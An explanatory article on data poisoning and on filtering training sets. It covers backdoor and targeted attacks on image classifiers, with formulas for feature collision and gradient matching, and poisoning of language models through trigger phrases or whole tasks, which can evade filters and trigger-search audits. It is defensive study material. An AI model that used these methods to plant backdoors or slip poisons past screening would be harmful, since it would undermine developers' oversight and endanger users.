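# Detecting poisoned training data by data valuation and filtering

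## What data poisoning is and how a training set is screened

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters a few training examples so that the trained model behaves in a way its developers did not intend and may not notice. Each added or altered example is called a poison. The first known attack, which the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates to 2006, targeted a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms.

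One of the most direct defenses against data poisoning is to screen the training set. Defenders score every training example, remove the examples with the worst scores, and train on the rest. Data valuation provides one kind of score, which is how much an example helps or harms utility. Utility is the measured performance of a model trained on a given set of examples.

### How a model learns from examples

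A model is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. For an image classifier, a training example is a pair: a picture and a label such as "dog". A loss function turns the gap between the model's answer and the label into a single number, small for a good answer and large for a bad one, and training is the search for parameters that make the average loss small. Developers of large models nearly always run that search by gradient descent, which goes in steps. At each step the training program takes a small batch *B* of examples and computes for each example *z* its gradient, the direction and size of the change to the parameters that the example calls for. It then moves the parameters θ by the average:

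θ_new = θ_old − η · (1/|*B*|) · Σ ∇L(*z*; θ_old)

Here L(*z*; θ) is the loss on example *z*, and the learning rate η sets the length of the step. The minus sign is there because ∇L points towards higher loss.

A poison affects the model only through this sum. A single poison changes the parameters very little, and clean examples in later batches may undo the change. A group of poisons has more effect if its members push the parameters in the same direction. For models that train on paired images and text, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) derive in *TraceGuard* that, to a first approximation, the group's joint effect depends on how often the attacker's pattern occurs and on whether the poisons' gradients reinforce or cancel one another. Large networks also have enough spare capacity to memorise odd examples without getting noticeably worse at ordinary ones, as Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025)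 point out in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) splits a classifier into a feature extractor and a final classification layer. The extractor converts the input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input inside the model, and the final layer computes the answer from the embedding. Two photographs of dogs should have embeddings that are close together even if almost none of their pixels match. Several attacks and many filters work on embeddings rather than the raw picture or text.

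Models are often trained in two stages, and an attacker can target either one. Pretraining starts from random parameters and uses a very large, general dataset. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose. Much of the older image work keeps the feature extractor fixed during fine-tuning and adjusts only the last layer. Chatbot developers use fine-tuning to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful ones.

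### How outsiders' data gets in

Web-scale collections hold far more examples than anyone can read, and some are not fixed files. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million image addresses with captions, and whoever trains on it must download the images themselves. Some of the domain names in those addresses lapse, and anyone who buys one controls what its old addresses return. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images. They also found that Wikipedia's periodic snapshots, from which many text datasets derive, copy articles at predictable times. A false edit timed just before the copy can therefore end up in the permanent snapshot even if an editor reverts it minutes later.

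Attackers can also poison training data by posting comments on web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, scanned 181,857 crawled pages and simulated inserting comments, without posting anything on live sites. About 3.4% of the pages had comments, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages carrying them then passed the usual rule-based, language and quality filters. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of crawled pages would carry an inserted comment into the training set. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining collection, which is 0.067%.

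Fine-tuning data comes in smaller quantities, often from outside contractors, and an attacker might become one of those contractors. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) mention this route in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* and add that researchers have studied its practicality less.

The known cases of data poisoning are crude. Cinà and colleagues list Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up offensive statements from its users, and a group of extremists who mislabelled pictures to distort Google's image search. Carlini and colleagues searched two large image datasets for domains that had changed owners and now served altered pictures, and found no sign of an attack. The evidence for subtler poisoning therefore comes from laboratory experiments, which show that the attacks work but do not show how many people are trying them.

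### The attacker and the defender

In the standard threat model, the attacker controls some of the training examples but not the training code or the finished model. Zhao and colleagues distinguish attacks that alter only the labels, only the inputs, or both. Sometimes the attacker cannot choose the labels. In NIST's example, anyone can submit a file to a platform that collects malware, but antivirus software then labels it. This constraint leads to the clean-label attack, in which every altered example still carries the label a human would give it, so a reviewer who checks pictures against labels finds no mismatch.

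Researchers often assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its training data. Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that this is not always realistic, but it tests a defence against the worst case.

The crudest poisoning attacks aim for general damage, such as making a spam filter so unreliable that its owner switches it off. Owners can usually see such damage in their standard performance figures. More careful attackers want either an error on one chosen input, such as a particular photograph, or a backdoor, which is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a pattern of pixels, a word or a topic. A backdoor requires an extra step, because the attacker must get the poisons into the training data and later get the trigger into the model's input. In either case the model passes ordinary tests, because they contain neither the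 chosen input nor the trigger.

Defenders differ in what information they have. Some have a reference set, a small set of examples that they trust to be clean, although an attacker may have tampered with it too. They can check whether a training example raises or lowers performance on this set. Others have already seen the attack happen and have an affected input, one on which the poisoned model misbehaves. They can look for the training examples with the most influence on that input, meaning those that most change the model's output on it. Many defenders have neither. Li and colleagues assume such a defender, who does not know the attack, its target, the share of poisons, or whether there are any poisons at all. This defender can only look for examples that stand out, or for suspicious patterns across the collection.

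### Score, rank, remove, train

The routine is much the same with any of these resources. The defender scores every example, ranks the examples by score, removes the worst and trains on the rest.

Filters score training examples in different ways. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) divides the methods for measuring an example's effect on a model into two classes. Retraining-based methods train the model again on different subsets of the data and compare the results. Gradient-based methods compare the gradient of a training example with the gradient on the input of interest. Retraining measures the effect more directly but takes much more computation. The simplest version leaves out one example at a time, which requires *n* further rounds of training for *n* examples. Other filters don't measure an effect on the model and instead score examples by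 their embeddings or by repeated text.

It is then trivial to rank the examples but harder to choose how many to remove. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, removed the worst-scoring 10% of a poisoned collection of some three million captioned images and retrained from scratch, with little loss of ordinary performance. They call choosing the amount to remove challenging, and 10% was simply the figure they tried. The defender seldom knows what share of the data is poisoned, and no fixed percentage suits every case. When Li and colleagues poisoned 20% of a collection and removed a fixed 5%, the attack still succeeded 97.6% of the time. Their own method, which uses the data to set how much to remove, removed 20.07% of that collection, including every poisoned example, and the success rate dropped to 4%. But when they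 tested it against the same attack at four poisoning rates under 5%, it found none of the poisoned examples and discarded a tenth of the data each time.

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) groups defences by whether they act before, during or after training. Removing poisoned examples belongs to the first stage, as do measures that keep them out of the dataset. Carlini and colleagues proposed that dataset maintainers publish a cryptographic fingerprint of every file so that downloaders can tell whether an image has changed. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets Carlini's team examined adopted the idea. During training, developers can make learning less sensitive to poisoned examples, for instance by training several models and taking the majority prediction, or by using a loss that excludes the worst-fitting examples. After training, a defender with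 access to the model's internals and a small clean dataset can look for signs of a backdoor, catch inputs that contain a trigger, or train the model to remove the backdoor behaviour.

Data valuation does not fit this scheme neatly because many of its scores require a trained model. To compute these scores, the defender trains on the suspect data, then scores the examples and trains again on the ones kept.

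### Measuring a filter, and the problem of base rates

Recall, which some papers call the detection rate or true positive rate, is the share of all poisons that a filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisons. Calculating either one requires the true list of poisons, which a defender outside an experiment doesn't have. The attack success rate is the share of affected inputs on which the model trained after filtering does what the attacker wanted. Researchers report it alongside the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

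Many papers give the false positive rate, the share of clean examples that the filter flags, in place of precision. The two can leave very different impressions. Suppose that 50 poisons sit among 50,000 examples, and that a filter flags 95% of the poisons and 5% of the clean examples. On average it flags 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 poisons and 0.05 × 49,950 = 2,497.5 clean examples, about 2,545 in all, so that

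precision = 47.5 / 2,545 ≈ 1.9%.

More than 98% of flagged examples are clean. Clean examples outnumber poisoned ones by 999 to 1, so a small error rate on clean examples produces far more false flags than correct ones. For even half the flags to be correct, the filter could flag only about one clean example in a thousand.

These rates are realistic. Across 19 attacks, the filter of Li and colleagues flagged an average of 98.4% of poisons and 5.4% of clean examples. It also removed 5 to 10% of the data from collections that contained no poison, and 20% when those collections combined several sources. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that clean examples can look unusual for many reasons, including labelling mistakes, measurement errors and rarity. A flag is therefore weak evidence that an example is poisoned, and even weaker evidence that its contributor intended harm.

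If the defender deletes flagged examples automatically and has plenty of data, losing 5% of the clean examples may do little harm. The errors are a bigger problem if a person has to review all 2,545 flagged examples, or if the errors fall mostly on one kind of data. In the mixed collection just mentioned, the filter removed 41% of the examples from one source and under 6% of those from another.

### Why the poisons left behind decide the outcome

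A filter can stop an attack without finding every poisoned document, because an attack usually needs some minimum number of them. Souly and colleagues pretrained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100, it failed. A filter that caught 150 of the 250, a recall of 60%, would have left 100 and so should have been enough. Souly and colleagues did not test such a filter, and their backdoor simply made the model produce gibberish, so the threshold will differ for other attacks. In general, a filter with recall *r* leaves (1 − *r*)*N* of *N* poisoned documents in the training set, and the defender needs that number to be smaller than the attack requires.

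When *N* is large, a filter can remove nearly all the poisons and still leave enough for the attack to succeed. In the spoken-command experiments in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026), a filter that removed 99% of the poisons left 54 of them, and a few dozen were enough to make the attack success rate rise sharply. The model's accuracy stayed at about 94.7%, so routine testing would not have revealed the attack.

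Attacks also weaken at different rates as their poisons are removed. Li and colleagues ran a control in which they removed only the poisons their filter had found, kept every clean example, and trained on what remained. The filter had found 92% of the poisons of an attack named TokenSwap, and removing them cut its success rate from 76.8% to 6.5%, though in a separate comparison the complete filter left it at 39%. The filter had found 91% of the poisons of another attack, ToxicTextCLIP, but removing them only cut its success rate from 81.2% to 79.0%. When the other 9% were removed as well, the rate fell to 1.55%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but the drop from 79.0% to 1.55% is large.

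## How poisoned examples plant a backdoor or a targeted error

How poisoned examples change what a model learns determines how many of them an attack needs and what marks they carry. Research on image classifiers between 2017 and 2020 produced four attacks that work in different ways. BadNets and its clean-label successor plant backdoors. Feature collision and gradient matching cause an error on one photograph that the attacker chooses in advance, and they need no trigger. Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes such as "airplane" and "frog".

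### Backdoors with changed labels

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, attacked a program that recognises traffic signs. They copied training pictures of stop signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each copy, changed the label to "speed limit" and added the copies to the training set.

The loss on these copies starts out high, because everything in the picture except the square indicates a stop sign. All the copies contain the same square, so their gradients all strengthen the connection between the square and the answer "speed limit". This lowers the loss without the model having to memorise each copy separately. Meanwhile, the clean stop signs keep the model classifying ordinary stop signs correctly. The model therefore learns one extra rule, to answer "speed limit" wherever there is a yellow square.

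*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. A backdoor is a shortcut that someone plants deliberately. The rule about the yellow square fits the poisoned training data and does not reduce performance on ordinary tests.

Gu and colleagues tested three triggers: a square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The poisoned models misclassified 90 to 94% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 87.1 to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for an unpoisoned model. The researchers also photographed a real stop sign with a Post-it note on it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

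Some of the damage does not show in the averages. Accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3% with the bomb trigger, and by 3.6 and 5.4 percentage points with the other two. A defender with an unpoisoned model for comparison might have noticed this by checking each class separately. But a backdoor does not always cause such a drop. In a simpler experiment on handwritten digits, a single bright pixel in the corner worked as a trigger, and the error rate on clean digits never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points.

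Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who trains the model on a customer's behalf, and in some of the digit experiments they also adjusted the training settings. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Tsipras, Turner and Mądry, 2019) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only the training data. On CIFAR-10, the attack was very effective with about 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the training set.

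The most obvious trace is the wrong label. Tsipras and colleagues trained a small classifier on 1,024 clean pictures, then used its loss on each picture to rank a training set containing 100 poisoned pictures. The 300 pictures with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, while a random 300 would contain fewer than one on average. Anyone looking through those 300 would see trucks and ships labeled as birds.

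The backdoor also left a trace in the trained sign recogniser, where three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer responded only when the trigger was present. A stop sign with a sticker and a genuine speed-limit sign may therefore share a label but produce different patterns of activity, and several filters search for such a split within a class. The same neurons still responded to the trigger after Gu and colleagues retrained the model's final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The trigger cut the retrained model's accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%, so a backdoor planted in one training stage can still do damage after the next.

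*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which another team removed a random half of the BadNets poisoned examples and retrained the model, but the backdoor survived.

### Other triggers, and the traces of a pasted patch

Later attackers designed their triggers instead of making an arbitrary choice like the yellow square. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, started from a trained model. They picked a few neurons and tuned the pixels of a small patch until those neurons responded strongly, in one example raising the response from 0.1 to 10. They then retrained part of the model so that activating these neurons produced the answer they wanted. An ordinary logo worked badly as a trigger because it weakly affected many neurons, and strengthening all of those connections impaired the model's normal behaviour.

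This attack modified the model directly and didn't need the original training data. Researchers who test filters have since reused its patterns, especially a small square called the Trojan square. For a defender, the square is much like the BadNets patch because both are visible marks that look the same on every mislabeled picture.

Patches also leave a trace that is easier to measure than to see. A picture can be written as a sum of waves, from slow changes of shade across the whole frame to fine ripples between neighbouring pixels. Photographs consist mostly of slow waves because colours tend to change gradually, but the sharp edges of a pasted square require fine ripples. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) compared the waves in clean and triggered pictures and found excess fine ripples with every trigger it examined, including the BadNets and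 Trojan squares, whole pictures blended faintly into others, and noise too weak for people to notice. A detector trained on this difference flagged 98.5% of triggered pictures on average.

Zeng and colleagues then made a trigger without the excess ripples, using a faint, smooth pattern spread over the entire picture. When they poisoned a tenth of CIFAR-10 with it, the attack succeeded 97.25% of the time, and accuracy on clean pictures was 84.5%, compared with 85.5% without poisoning. The excess ripples therefore came from how people had been drawing triggers, and a backdoor can work without them, although the poisoned pictures still have wrong labels.

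The smooth trigger also illustrates shortcut learning, since the model learned it well before it could tell the ten classes apart. The trigger's success rate reached around 95% within the first epoch (one pass through the training data), while the model's accuracy on the training pictures was still below 30%.

### Backdoors in which every label is right

An attacker could adapt BadNets to avoid wrong labels by pasting the square onto pictures of birds and keeping the label "bird", but this failed when Tsipras and colleagues tried it. Even when they poisoned 1,250 of the 5,000 pictures in the target class, the attack's success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes.

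A model can easily fit a picture of a bird labelled "bird" from the beak, the wings and the general shape. Once it has learned these features, the loss on the picture and its gradient are close to zero, so the picture does little to push the model towards using the square.

Tsipras and colleagues therefore made the birds harder for a model to recognise, while keeping them recognisable to people. The more effective of their two methods changes the pixels slightly, in the direction that most increases the loss of a separately trained classifier. The other uses an image generator to shift the picture a little towards a different class. They then added the trigger to the altered pictures. The usual features of a bird no longer reduce the loss on these pictures but the trigger does, so the model learns to use the trigger.

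With 75 of these poisoned examples, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the classes, while the plain version had no effect with fewer than 300. Test accuracy fell only when Tsipras and colleagues poisoned every picture in a class. The model then relied entirely on the trigger and misclassified the whole class when the trigger was absent.

They also checked the mechanism directly by measuring the loss on each poison with and without its trigger. With the trigger, the loss was about the same as for clean pictures and often much lower. Without it, the loss stayed high throughout training, which shows that the model never learned to recognise these birds as birds.

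The strength of the attack depends on how the pictures are made difficult. Adding a little random noise to the poisons strengthened the attack, but adding a lot weakened it. Tsipras and colleagues suggest this is because the attacker will later put the trigger on a clear picture of, say, a truck, where it has to outweigh everything that indicates a truck. In their account, if the poisons are mostly noise, the model can fit them with a connection to the trigger that is too weak to override the features of a clear truck. If the poisons contain misleading features of another class, the model has to learn a connection strong enough to override those features. The noise experiment fits this account, but other explanations are possible.

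This attack is much harder to detect than BadNets because no label is wrong. Ranking the training set by the poisoned model's own loss does not help, because the poisons have unusually low loss. They should be hard to classify for a model trained on separate, trusted data, since the attacker chose the changes to have that effect, but many clean images will be hard to classify too. The remaining clue is the trigger, a mark that recurs within a single class, but it can be faint. Tsipras and colleagues got a barely visible version to work with 300 poisons, and in most cases a bold version of the same mark then set off the backdoor almost every time.

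### Feature collision

Feature collision aims at a single photograph, the target, and leaves it untouched. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced the attack. Suppose the attacker wants a particular photograph of a fish to come out as "dog". The attacker takes an ordinary picture of a dog and alters it so that it still looks like a dog to people but has nearly the same embedding as the fish. The poison is the solution to

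p = argmin_x ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The target *t* is the photograph of the fish, and the base *b* is the ordinary picture of a dog. The poison *p* is the candidate picture *x* that minimizes the whole expression. The feature extractor *f* maps a picture to its embedding, taken from the layer just before the final classification layer. The first term is the squared distance between the embeddings of *x* and *t*, and the second is the squared distance between the pixels of *x* and *b*, multiplied by β. A larger β keeps the poison closer to the original dog picture but can leave its embedding farther from the fish's. Both terms can be small at once because many tiny changes to the pixels can add up to a large change in the embedding.

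To see how this affects a classifier, suppose an embedding has only two numbers, so that every picture is a point on a plane. All the dogs lie within 1 unit of (−2, 0), and nearly all the fish lie within 1 unit of (2, 0). A classifier trained on these pictures separates them with a vertical line through the origin. The target is an unusual fish at (1.5, 2.5), well inside the fish half of the plane. The poison is labeled "dog", but its embedding is at (1.4, 2.5), right beside the target.

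Now the developer trains the final layer with the poison included. The line has to put the poison on the dog side while keeping the ordinary fish on the fish side, which it can do by tilting to the right. For example, the line through (0.5, 0) and (2, 3) has all the dogs and the poison on its upper left and all the ordinary fish on its lower right. The target is also on the upper left, so the classifier now labels it a dog. A line could in principle pass between the poison and the target, but the target is not in the training set, so the loss does not penalize putting it on the dog side.

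Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, a large pretrained network. They froze its feature extractor and trained only the final layer, on 900 images of dogs and 900 of fish. In 1,099 trials, each with a different target, one poisoned example was always enough to make the model misclassify the target. The median confidence in these wrong answers was 99.6%, while accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The decision boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average.

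In the two-dimensional illustration, the attack works because the target is an outlier. The real embeddings had 2,048 dimensions, which gave the final layer more adjustable weights than there were training images. Some boundary therefore always fits every example, including the poison, whether or not the target is an outlier. Shafahi and colleagues do not expect a 100% success rate in general.

The attack was much weaker when they trained all the layers of a small pretrained network on CIFAR-10. A single poison, a frog image whose embedding matched that of the target airplane, failed. Training hardly moved the final boundary but changed the earlier layers, so that the poison's embedding moved back among the frogs while the target's stayed with the airplanes.

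The frozen and the fully trained network respond differently because the collision exploits a flaw in one particular feature extractor. If the extractor is frozen, the flaw remains and the poison stays beside the target in feature space, so training can only move the decision boundary. If the extractor can change, training on a correctly labelled frog repairs the flaw, which works against the attacker's objective.

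Shafahi and colleagues made 50 poisons from 50 different base pictures and blended a faint copy of the target into each one at 30% opacity. This made it hard for the network to find features that separated the target from all 50 poisons, and the target's embedding moved with theirs into the wrong class. The attack made the network classify a bird as a dog about 60% of the time. It made the network classify an airplane as a frog 53% of the time with randomly chosen airplanes, and 70% of the time with the airplanes the model was least confident about before the attack. The network was weak, with 74.5% accuracy before any poisoning.

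In feature collision, a poison's label matches its image but not the labels of its neighbours in the embedding space, as when a frog is surrounded by airplanes. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) proposes a filter based on this mismatch. Both the mismatch and the attack depend on the feature extractor, since a poison that collides with the target in one extractor may not do so in another. According to *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), feature collision is reliable when the attacker knows the victim's model. If the attacker has blended the target into the poisons, a faint image of it may also be visible, but Shafahi and colleagues report that for some targets even 30% opacity is not noticeable.

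### Gradient matching

In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) sought an attack that would work on a model trained from scratch, where there is no fixed extractor to exploit. They started from the crudest method, which is to put the target itself into the training set with the wrong label. This would certainly succeed, because training would fit that example like any other, and its gradient would push the parameters towards the error.

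Under the clean-label rule the attacker cannot add that example. But other examples can supply a similar gradient. Geiping and colleagues take a number of ordinary pictures from the class they want as the answer and change their pixels slightly, until the gradients of these pictures add up to an imitation of the one that is missing. Write *g*_t for the gradient that the target would have with the wrong label, and *g*_1, …, *g*_P for the gradients of the *P* poisons with their correct labels. The attacker minimises

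B = 1 − (*g*_t · Σ*g*_i) / (‖*g*_t‖ ‖Σ*g*_i‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the sum of the poisons' gradients and *g*_t, so *B* is 0 when the two point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. *B* ignores the size of the gradients, which varies too much during training to match. The attacker computes all of this on a single clean, trained model.

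A short calculation shows why it works. Let L_t be the loss on the target with the wrong label, so that a low L_t means the model makes the error. Suppose an ordinary training step moves the parameters θ by −η*G*, where *G* is the average gradient of the batch. To a first approximation,

L_t(θ − η*G*) ≈ L_t(θ) − η (*g*_t · *G*)

If *g*_t · *G* is positive, the step makes the error more likely, even though the target is not in the batch and every label in the batch is correct. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the gradients stay aligned throughout training and the steps are small enough, L_t keeps falling and its gradient goes to zero.

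The weak point is the assumption that the gradients stay aligned, since the attacker aligns them for only one setting of the parameters and training passes through many. The support for this assumption is experimental. Geiping and colleagues tracked the angle between the gradients while training ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, from random parameters. With the poisons in the training set, the average alignment stayed positive throughout. Training on clean data tended to push the network away from the targeted error.

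A gradient-matching attack that poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, changing no pixel by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, succeeded on ResNet-18 in 90% of trials. With the feature-collision objective in the same set-up, the attack succeeded in 1.25%. On a shallower, six-layer network with a looser limit on pixel changes, gradient matching succeeded in 86% of trials and feature collision in 52.5%, so depth seems to protect against feature collision far more than against gradient matching. These rates come from only ten targets, with eight newly trained models for each.

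The attack also works on a larger scale. On ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs, it succeeded about 80% of the time with 0.05% of the pictures poisoned and no pixel changed by more than 8. Preparing the poisons took less than four hours on a graphics processor. Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's commercial training service, knowing nothing about the models it used. The wrong label ranked first in one run out of five and in the top five in every run. That test used a single target and more visible changes to the pixels.

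Poisons made by gradient matching lack most of the traces that the other attacks leave. They have correct labels and no trigger, and their embeddings are spread out like those of clean images instead of clustering around the target. In Geiping and colleagues' tests, filters based on embeddings did little better than chance.

The poisons still leave a trace in the gradients because there are so few of them. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, argue that if an attacker can add only a few examples, those examples must strongly influence the target for the attack to succeed. An ordinary input has many weak influences and very few strong ones, so an unusual number of strong ones is suspicious. This influence is specific to the target, so a defender who has no affected input must check every input that might be a target.

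### The attacks under equal conditions

The success rates above are hard to compare, because each team chose its own network, dataset and limit on how far a picture may change. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reran several of the attacks. In conditions close to those of the original papers, feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials and the clean-label backdoor in 86%. But the rate for feature collision fell to 51% when the victim used a more common training method and randomly flipped and cropped the training pictures, as is standard. It fell to 7% when the target photograph was a mirror image of the one the attacker had prepared for.

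Some of the "clean-label" poisons were visibly altered. The feature-collision objective discourages changes to the base picture but sets no limit on them, and in one case it made a picture of a cat unrecognisable.

Schwarzschild and colleagues compared the attacks under common rules, which allowed no pixel to change by more than 8 on the scale of 0 to 255. With 500 poisons in CIFAR-10 and training from scratch, feature collision succeeded in 1.3% of trials, the clean-label backdoor in 1% and gradient matching in 26%. The limit especially restricts the clean-label backdoor, because it also applies to the trigger in the training pictures. Feature collision was designed for a frozen extractor, but even in that setting, with 25 poisons among 2,500 pictures, it succeeded in only 22% of trials when the attacker had the victim's extractor and 7% otherwise.

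These figures offer defenders only limited reassurance, because they describe attackers who work under tight limits and mostly do not adapt to the victim. Gradient matching, the newest of the four attacks, remained a real threat under the same rules. BadNets was not part of the comparison, and it was not designed to keep its changes small or its labels correct.

Li, Li and colleagues tested defences using BadNets, Zeng and colleagues' smooth trigger, and gradient matching. They used 500 poisons in CIFAR-10. In CIFAR-100, which is the same size but has 100 classes, they used 125, except for BadNets, which needed 350 to be effective. Tsipras and colleagues had needed only about 75 on CIFAR-10. The minimum number of poisons evidently depends on the dataset and the details of the attack, and Schwarzschild and colleagues found that it is not a fixed percentage of the training set.

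A filter that succeeds against one of these attacks may fail against another, because it can only use the traces that are there:

| Attack | Label changed? | Trigger needed? | Visible trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | Yes | Yes | Wrong labels; the same patch on many pictures; excess fine ripples; neurons that respond only to the patch |
| Trojan square | Yes | Yes | Wrong labels; a conspicuous square; excess fine ripples |
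| Smooth frequency trigger | Yes | Yes | Wrong labels; no patch and no excess ripples |
| Clean-label backdoor | No | Yes | A mark that recurs within one class, sometimes faint; pictures that a cleanly trained model finds hard |
| Feature collision | No | No | An embedding among pictures of another class; sometimes a ghost of the target |
| Gradient matching | No | No | Nothing in labels or embeddings; strong influence on the target, which shows only if the defender examines that input |

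## Poisoning the data of language models

The image classifiers above choose from a fixed list of classes. A language model has no such list. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. For a text of *T* tokens, training lowers the loss

L = −(1/*T*) · Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Every token serves as the label for the tokens before it. The model generates text by repeatedly picking a next token and adding it to the text so far.

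A poison for a language model is a text in which a trigger is followed by something the attacker chose. As with the yellow square on the stop signs, the gradients of the poisons add up and strengthen the connection between the trigger and what follows it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the result as a learned conditional instruction to do what the attacker chose if the trigger appears.

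Checking labels helps a defender much less with language models, because a prompt can have many acceptable answers. A stop sign labelled "speed limit" is plainly wrong, but a poem that mentions Guatemala is an acceptable answer to a request for a poem. The trigger can be a phrase, a topic or a whole kind of task, and an honest user may supply it by accident. The harm can be a slanted answer, gibberish or, if the model operates a computer, a command that runs on the user's machine.

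### A phrase that changes the answer

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many tasks at once, each written as an instruction with a response, so that the model learns to follow instructions it has not seen before. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* that a backdoor can spread between tasks in the same way. They trained a model on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, for judging whether a text was positive or negative, or whether it was toxic. They put poisoned examples containing the phrase "James Bond" into five of these datasets. In the simplest version, the poisoned examples were negative texts labeled "positive".

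They then inserted the phrase into negative texts from thirteen tasks that were not in the training data. With 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the training set, a three-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of these texts as positive. Its accuracy on ordinary texts did not change.

The attack also worked with correct labels, though less well: 55.6% with 100 poisons and 77.6% with 400. To choose these poisons, Wan and colleagues reasoned from a much simpler classifier that adds up one weight per phrase. If *s* is the total score of a text labelled "positive" and *x* is the number of times the trigger occurs in it, the gradient for the trigger's weight is

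−*x* / (1 + e^*s*)

This effect is largest when the phrase occurs often and everything else makes the text look negative. The most effective correctly labelled poisons are therefore slightly positive texts that a model would misread as negative. The clean-label backdoor for images relies on the same principle.

Wrongly labelled poisons have a high loss early in training, which a defender can use to find them. After two passes through the data, discarding the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss removed half of these poisons. Retraining on the rest cut the misclassification rate to 35.2% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.0%. Timing matters, because after six passes the model had fitted the poisons too, and a defender would have had to discard 53.2% of the data to remove half of them.

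The language model became good at the ordinary tasks before it learned the trigger, whereas the image classifier learned the smooth trigger before it could tell the classes apart. Pretraining had probably taught the language model most of what the ordinary tasks required, but the link between James Bond and praise was new.

Wan and colleagues also tried a more ambitious attack, in which the poisons were meant to make the model fail at any task whose input contained the phrase. The attack did much more damage when the poisons were spread over more tasks. When they put 756 poisons into two of the 756 training tasks, scores on unseen tasks fell by an average of 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points an unpoisoned model lost on the same altered inputs. Spreading the same number over 36 tasks lowered scores by 43 to 46 points.

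### A whole task as the trigger

Poisoning does not require a trigger phrase. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) studied poisoning in which the task itself triggers the behaviour. For example, an attacker who wants every poem the model writes to mention a certain country adds a few requests for poems to the training data, with responses that mention that country. The attack success rate is the share of responses on the target task that contain the planted content. The spillover rate, which the attacker wants close to zero, is the same share for all other tasks.

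They fine-tuned 12 open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks, plus ten poisoned examples. The attack's average success rate was 38.8% across 16 versions, which varied the planted content and how often it appeared. For 11 of the models, the version that worked best against each one succeeded more than 70% of the time, and the highest rate was 91.5%. Spillover averaged 0.47%, and scores on standard benchmarks changed by about one percentage point. Mentioning the planted content five times in each poisoned example, rather than once, roughly doubled the success rate. The success rate fell from 34% for 100-word responses to 12% for 1,000-word responses.

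The clean examples never include the target task, which favours the attacker because the ten poisoned examples are the only ones of that task in the fine-tuning data. A dataset with several hundred clean poems would presumably be harder to poison.

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) used the same threat model to build 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, with 10, 30 or 50 poisons each, and added attacks that plant a whole sentence. Of the 108 attacks, 53 reached a success rate of at least 60%, but only 3 of the 36 on a task that called for long stories did. Of the 108 models, 23 produced the planted content in at least 60% of responses on some task other than the targeted one. *PoisonForge* reported low average spillover, but an average over many tasks can hide heavy leakage on one of them.

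This kind of poisoning defeats a common type of audit, which searches for a string of tokens that sets off the bad behaviour. The search fails because the trigger is a task rather than a particular string that an auditor can insert or remove.

### A number of documents, not a percentage

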